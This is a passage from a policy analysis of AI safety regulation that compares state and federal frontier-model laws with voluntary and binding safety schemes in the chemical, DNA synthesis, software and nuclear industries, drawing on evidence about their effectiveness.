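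Another objection is that companies may produce the right documents without making their models safer. A company that can be penalized for breaking its own framework has an incentive to write a vague one. Audits may not solve this problem, because an auditor will find it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. The industry group TechNet objected that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations".

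Low penalties make this worse. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and earns an extra $10 million a day from a new model (invented figures). California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals less than two and a half hours of those extra earnings, so it would hardly deter the company from skipping a risk assessment that would delay the launch by a week. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 30 days of the extra earnings. A large American company could easily treat the California penalty as a business expense, though it would probably worry more about the publicity.

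Binding rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. On paper, the RAISE Act covers a frontier model operating in New York wherever its developer is headquartered. But a Chinese company with no American offices or bank accounts has little reason to pay a fine, and a smaller one may fall below the Act's $500 million revenue threshold. The EU can threaten to restrict a model's availability, which matters to a company that wants European customers, but it can do very little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A law could still require a developer to test such a model before publishing the weights, while it can still decide to withhold them.

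### The bills before Congress

Congress has spent more effort on whether to override state AI laws than on whether to pass its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. That effort had stalled by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore still stand.

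The most developed federal proposal is a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the example above, a month-long violation could cost the company up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The draft would also have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year, ten times its current funding.

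In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, argued that the country should not fall behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, unions and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that states had protected the public while Congress did nothing. The draft would also have weakened at least one protection against misuse by giving developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York.

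Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with requirements that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped the House might vote on a combined package in December.

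The November elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so New York could probably keep its 72-hour deadline.

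## Voluntary and binding security schemes in other industries

Binding rules on AI are too new for anyone to compare their results with those of voluntary guidance. Older schemes in other industries provide better evidence, especially on pollution, where researchers have decades of data.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. This programme contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

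The programme had much in common with AI companies' promises. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but each company set its own targets. Members assessed themselves every year and sent the association the results, which no outsider had to check. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

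King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report by law to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they gave each plant a score:

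relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected from a plant of that size and type

Members of Responsible Care had dirtier plants than non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method, which in effect tests whether companies changed after joining or leaving. The results therefore provide no evidence that the programme reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it made members perform worse. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, so the total alone would have made the programme look successful.

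King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined a voluntary scheme because membership made poor performers look like everyone else and, after an accident, could help show that they had followed accepted practice. An AI company with weak safeguards could sign a voluntary White House commitment for the same reasons.

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company also harmed others in the industry, and that this harm shrank after Responsible Care began. Companies therefore had more reason to help each other prevent accidents than to cut routine pollution.

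A weapons attack that used a chatbot would hurt every AI developer's reputation, much as the Bhopal disaster hurt every chemical company's. Ordinary hacking with AI is closer to routine pollution, because it mostly harms outsiders and few people hear which model the hacker used. If the comparison holds, developers will do more voluntarily to prevent weapons attacks than to prevent hacking.

The association later tightened the programme and from 2005 required members to be certified by an outside auditor. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the reforms seemed to be helping, but later tests do not support this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic,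 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One possible reason is that the programme prescribed practices rather than results, so an auditor could certify a company that had every procedure in place but polluted as much as before.

### The 33/50 programme and the problem of selection

In 1991 the EPA wrote to the heads of thousands of companies and asked them to release less of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme was called 33/50 after its targets, a national cut of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed to take part. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and the main reward for joining was good publicity. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early.

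That figure overstates what the programme achieved. The EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before it sent the letters, so the total includes reductions companies had already made. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* adds that other laws, including the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, forced some of the cuts.

Selection makes the programme's effect even harder to detect. Companies choose whether to join, and those that were going to improve anyway have the most reason to. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 100 companies have already ordered equipment that will halve their emissions. They join because membership is free and brings a certificate. The other 90 stay out and cut emissions by 10%. Members' emissions then fall by 40 percentage points more than non-members', even though the programme had no effect.

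Selection can also work the other way. If the most polluting companies join to deflect criticism, as some did with Responsible Care, a useful programme may appear to have no effect. It may instead appear more effective than it is, because a polluting plant usually has cheap improvements left to make.

Researchers can correct for this by matching each member with a similar company that stayed out, or by using something that pushed companies to join but did not otherwise affect the result. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tried both. Their estimate of 3 accidents prevented per 100 plants relies on pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join but, they assume, did not itself prevent accidents. When they matched similar plants instead, the estimate fell to 0.66. Both estimates suggest that the programme helped, but the first is more than four times the second.

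Studies disagree about whether 33/50 had an effect. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared 2,034 plants, all owned by participating companies, according to whether each plant had made its own commitment. Emissions fell, but the plants' commitments did not explain the fall. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* also used plant-level data and found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants. According to *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption*, participants were 38% more likely to adopt practices that prevent pollution.

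The choice of comparison group may explain some of the conflict. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants with the same kind of owner, which removed many differences between companies that join and companies that don't. But if an owner joined and then told all its plants to cut emissions, participating and non-participating plants would both improve, and the comparison would miss the effect. Their result is good evidence that a plant's own promise added little, but weaker evidence that the whole programme did nothing.

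The effect of voluntary schemes is harder to study in AI companies than in factories because there are so few AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements and scored highest on the 2023 White House commitments, but they were probably the most willing from the start, and two companies are too few for statistical methods to reliably separate the effect of a scheme from that willingness.

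### How large the effects usually are

In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer of the research institute Resources for the Future brought together case studies of seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They concluded that such programmes probably cut pollution by no more than about 5% compared with what would have happened anyway. The estimates ranged from nothing to 28%. The 33/50 programme had by far the largest effect, and the energy programmes had much smaller ones.

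| Programme | Incentive | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise (United States) | Technical advice | Little or none on fuel use |
| German industry's climate declaration (cement makers) | None at first | Efficiency improved no faster than in the previous two decades |
| British climate change agreements | Part of a package with an energy tax and emissions trading | Modest |
| Danish energy agreements | A tax rebate, which a company had to repay if it broke the agreement | 2–8% reduction |

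Denmark's scheme had a kind of penalty that most voluntary schemes lack, but its effect was still small. Across the case studies, stronger incentives increased participation more than they increased what each company did. Some gains also faded. After two years, companies in Climate Wise were indistinguishable from those outside it, perhaps because the others had soon made the same changes.

Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies and found that voluntary programmes fell short of expectations. Darnall suggested that some companies outside the programmes had set themselves tougher goals than the programmes did.

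Morgenstern and Pizer still see a use for voluntary programmes where a law would be premature, take years or lack political support. All three conditions applied to American AI policy for most of 2025. But Morgenstern and Pizer find such programmes hard to defend where a government wants a large change in behaviour.

A small average effect also helps less against misuse than against pollution. If factories emit 5% less of a poison, people breathe in roughly 5% less of it, but if 5% of AI models get better safeguards, an attacker can use one of the other 95%.

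### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have the same difficulty with determined customers. A researcher emails a genetic sequence and receives the molecule by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA ordered this way, which showed that somebody might one day order the parts of a dangerous virus. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

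American nucleic acid screening policy grew out of "a progression of reactive steps" by government and companies, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey's *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The government has published voluntary screening guidance since 2010. Many of the largest suppliers screen, some through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But The Counterfactual's *S3741 and the Art of Not Dying* describes compliance as inconsistent and says that no country legally requires all suppliers to screen.

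In 2024 the United States used its research budget to create something close to a requirement. Suppliers had to declare that they followed a federal screening framework to win business paid for by federal research grants. This gave them a commercial reason to comply, although each company declared its own compliance. An executive order paused the framework in May 2025, and no replacement appears to have followed.

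Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis suppliers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also require audits, help suppliers detect a customer who splits an order among several of them, and allow fines of up to $750,000 for a company. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the audits would come with adversarial testing, in which testers pose as malicious customers. The bill does not seem to have become law.

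GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* praises the big suppliers' voluntary screening but still asks for a legal mandate, with records that would let investigators trace an order that screening missed. Without a mandate, a supplier that screens carefully pays for it and may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the people it most wants to stop can switch to that supplier too.

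Order screening by DNA synthesis companies is probably the closest parallel to frontier AI among these industries, because in both fields a person who means harm will look for the supplier with the weakest checks. The parallel fails for open-weight models, whose developers can't refuse users the way a DNA company can refuse an order.

### Chemical plants after their security rules lapsed

The United States moved from binding rules to voluntary ones for chemical plants. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, covered sites with enough dangerous material to attract terrorists. In 2023 they applied to about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. Owners had to write security plans that met 18 standards. CISA, which ran the programme, made about 160 inspections a month, the Press Herald reported, enough to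 reach every site in two years.

Congress let the law expire in July 2023. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reports that a trade association for specialty chemical makers had urged senators to renew it. Some members of Congress doubted that the rules worked and objected to their cost and their overlap with other regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*.

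The voluntary programme that remained, ChemLock, offers owners free security assessments, training and exercises. It soon shrank, with CISA's chemical security staff falling from 214 to 52 in a year and the agency stopping most on-site assessments in 2025. Budget cuts can also weaken inspections under a binding scheme, but the owners' legal duties would have stayed in place.

Company representatives told GAO that the worst loss was the vetting of staff for links to terrorism. Under the old rules, CISA checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 who were on it. The vetting cost roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 of public money per match. Whether this was good value depends on what those 13 people would have done, which nobody knows. Companies can't run the checks on their own because they have no access to the list.

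GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the checks to companies that want them. The Department of Homeland Security refused in August 2026, citing privacy, legal difficulties and cost. AI developers similarly depend on the government for classified knowledge about weapons, so their willingness to take part doesn't help if the government won't share it.

Nobody knows how much security has suffered. CISA has not studied the question and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. It also cannot draw up a new list of high-risk sites, because owners no longer have to report their chemicals. When the law required monitored intrusion alarms and background checks, CISA's inspectors still found sites without them. Owners have probably not become more careful now that the requirements and inspections have ended.

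The binding rules also had weaknesses. Harrell, who helped conceive the voluntary programme, told HSToday that the chemical industry "loves this regulation" because the standards never got tougher and almost nobody paid a fine. This leniency may partly explain why the industry wanted to keep the rules.

Company representatives told GAO that they used to discuss their weaknesses openly with their contacts at CISA, without fear of punishment, because they had known them for years. They trust the agency less now that those people have left, even though it can no longer penalise anyone. This suggests that companies may be frank even with an adviser who has power over them, and that CAISI's rapid turnover may discourage candour as much as the Commerce Department's power over exports does. The evidence is limited, though, because GAO spoke to only six companies and a few trade groups.

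### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 CISA asked software companies to sign a pledge to make their products safer. The pledge has seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), an end to default passwords, and a published policy for outsiders who report flaws. Signatories promised a good-faith effort and had a year to show measurable progress. CISA announced 68 signatories at the launch, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) counted 367 by July 2026.

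There is much less evidence on what signatories of CISA's secure-by-design pledge did. Companies that spoke to the press after six months said they had made significant improvements, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*. CISA links to progress reports, but the signatories write these themselves, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* says the agency does not endorse any company or product listed there. Jack Cable, a CISA official, told The Record that the pledge had helped companies make small improvements faster. Cable also said that CISA would not remove signatories that fell behind.

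Nobody appears to have compared signatories with other software companies. The comparison would not be very difficult, since an outsider can check whether a product ships with a default password or whether a company has published a policy on reporting flaws. Selection would still be a problem. CISA cites security programmes at Google and Microsoft as signs of the movement's success, but companies of that size would probably have run them anyway.

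A customer learns very little about a company from seeing it on a list that grows fivefold and never loses a member. The White House accord on AI has only six signatories, so officials and journalists can at least watch each one.

### Conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

The usual example of a successful voluntary scheme is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American plant operators set up to inspect one another after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute this to a small membership, weak competition between operators, and a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that could punish operators the institute could not persuade. King later listed penalties and impartial checks among the things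 successful schemes need. Most of this evidence comes from case studies, and the statistical evidence is more limited.

A credible threat of action by a regulator seems to have mattered in both the nuclear scheme and 33/50. Rees called the nuclear regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the regulator an assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator shut a plant down. For 33/50, Vidovic and Khanna cite two studies in which plants that the EPA inspected or penalised more often under clean air law were more likely to join.

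Frontier developers face a threat, but the export order against Anthropic showed that cooperating may not protect them from it. A nuclear operator, by contrast, knew what the institute's inspectors wanted and what would happen if it ignored them. The European code of practice is closer to the nuclear arrangement, because a company that signs it knows which law it is trying to comply with and who enforces that law.

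Outside checks on AI developers are in some ways stronger than those on the chemical companies. CAISI and UK AISI test safeguards by trying to break them, whereas early Responsible Care relied on a form signed by the chief executive. The auditors in the White House accord, who will work to each company's own standards, are more like the later Responsible Care certifiers, who made no measurable difference.

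Researchers could show that Responsible Care was failing to cut pollution, but only because a separate law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the scheme. AI companies have no similar duty to report on misuse. A law that required them to publish a few comparable figures, such as how long expert testers needed to defeat each model's safeguards, would let outsiders judge the voluntary schemes even if it required nothing else.

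Few schemes have managed to expel members who fail to comply. The chemical association had the power to do so but did not use it, and CISA has ruled out expulsion for its pledge. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law makes it risky for companies to punish a competitor, and AI developers are already defending a lawsuit over alleged coordination. The White House accord has no procedure for removing a company that breaks it.

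Expulsion would also be an ill-suited penalty for a frontier developer. A chemical company that left Responsible Care lost its membership badge, but its plants still had to report their emissions. If CAISI ended its agreement with a developer with poor safeguards, the government could no longer use that agreement to test the model it had most reason to worry about. Publicizing unfixed flaws would suit AI better, since CAISI could keep testing the company's models.

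There are few frontier AI developers, but they compete hard for customers. Regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators, so one that spent more on safety had little risk of losing customers to the others. AI developers also have much less time to get a scheme right than the chemical industry had. It took about 16 years to add compulsory outside certification to Responsible Care, while open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months.
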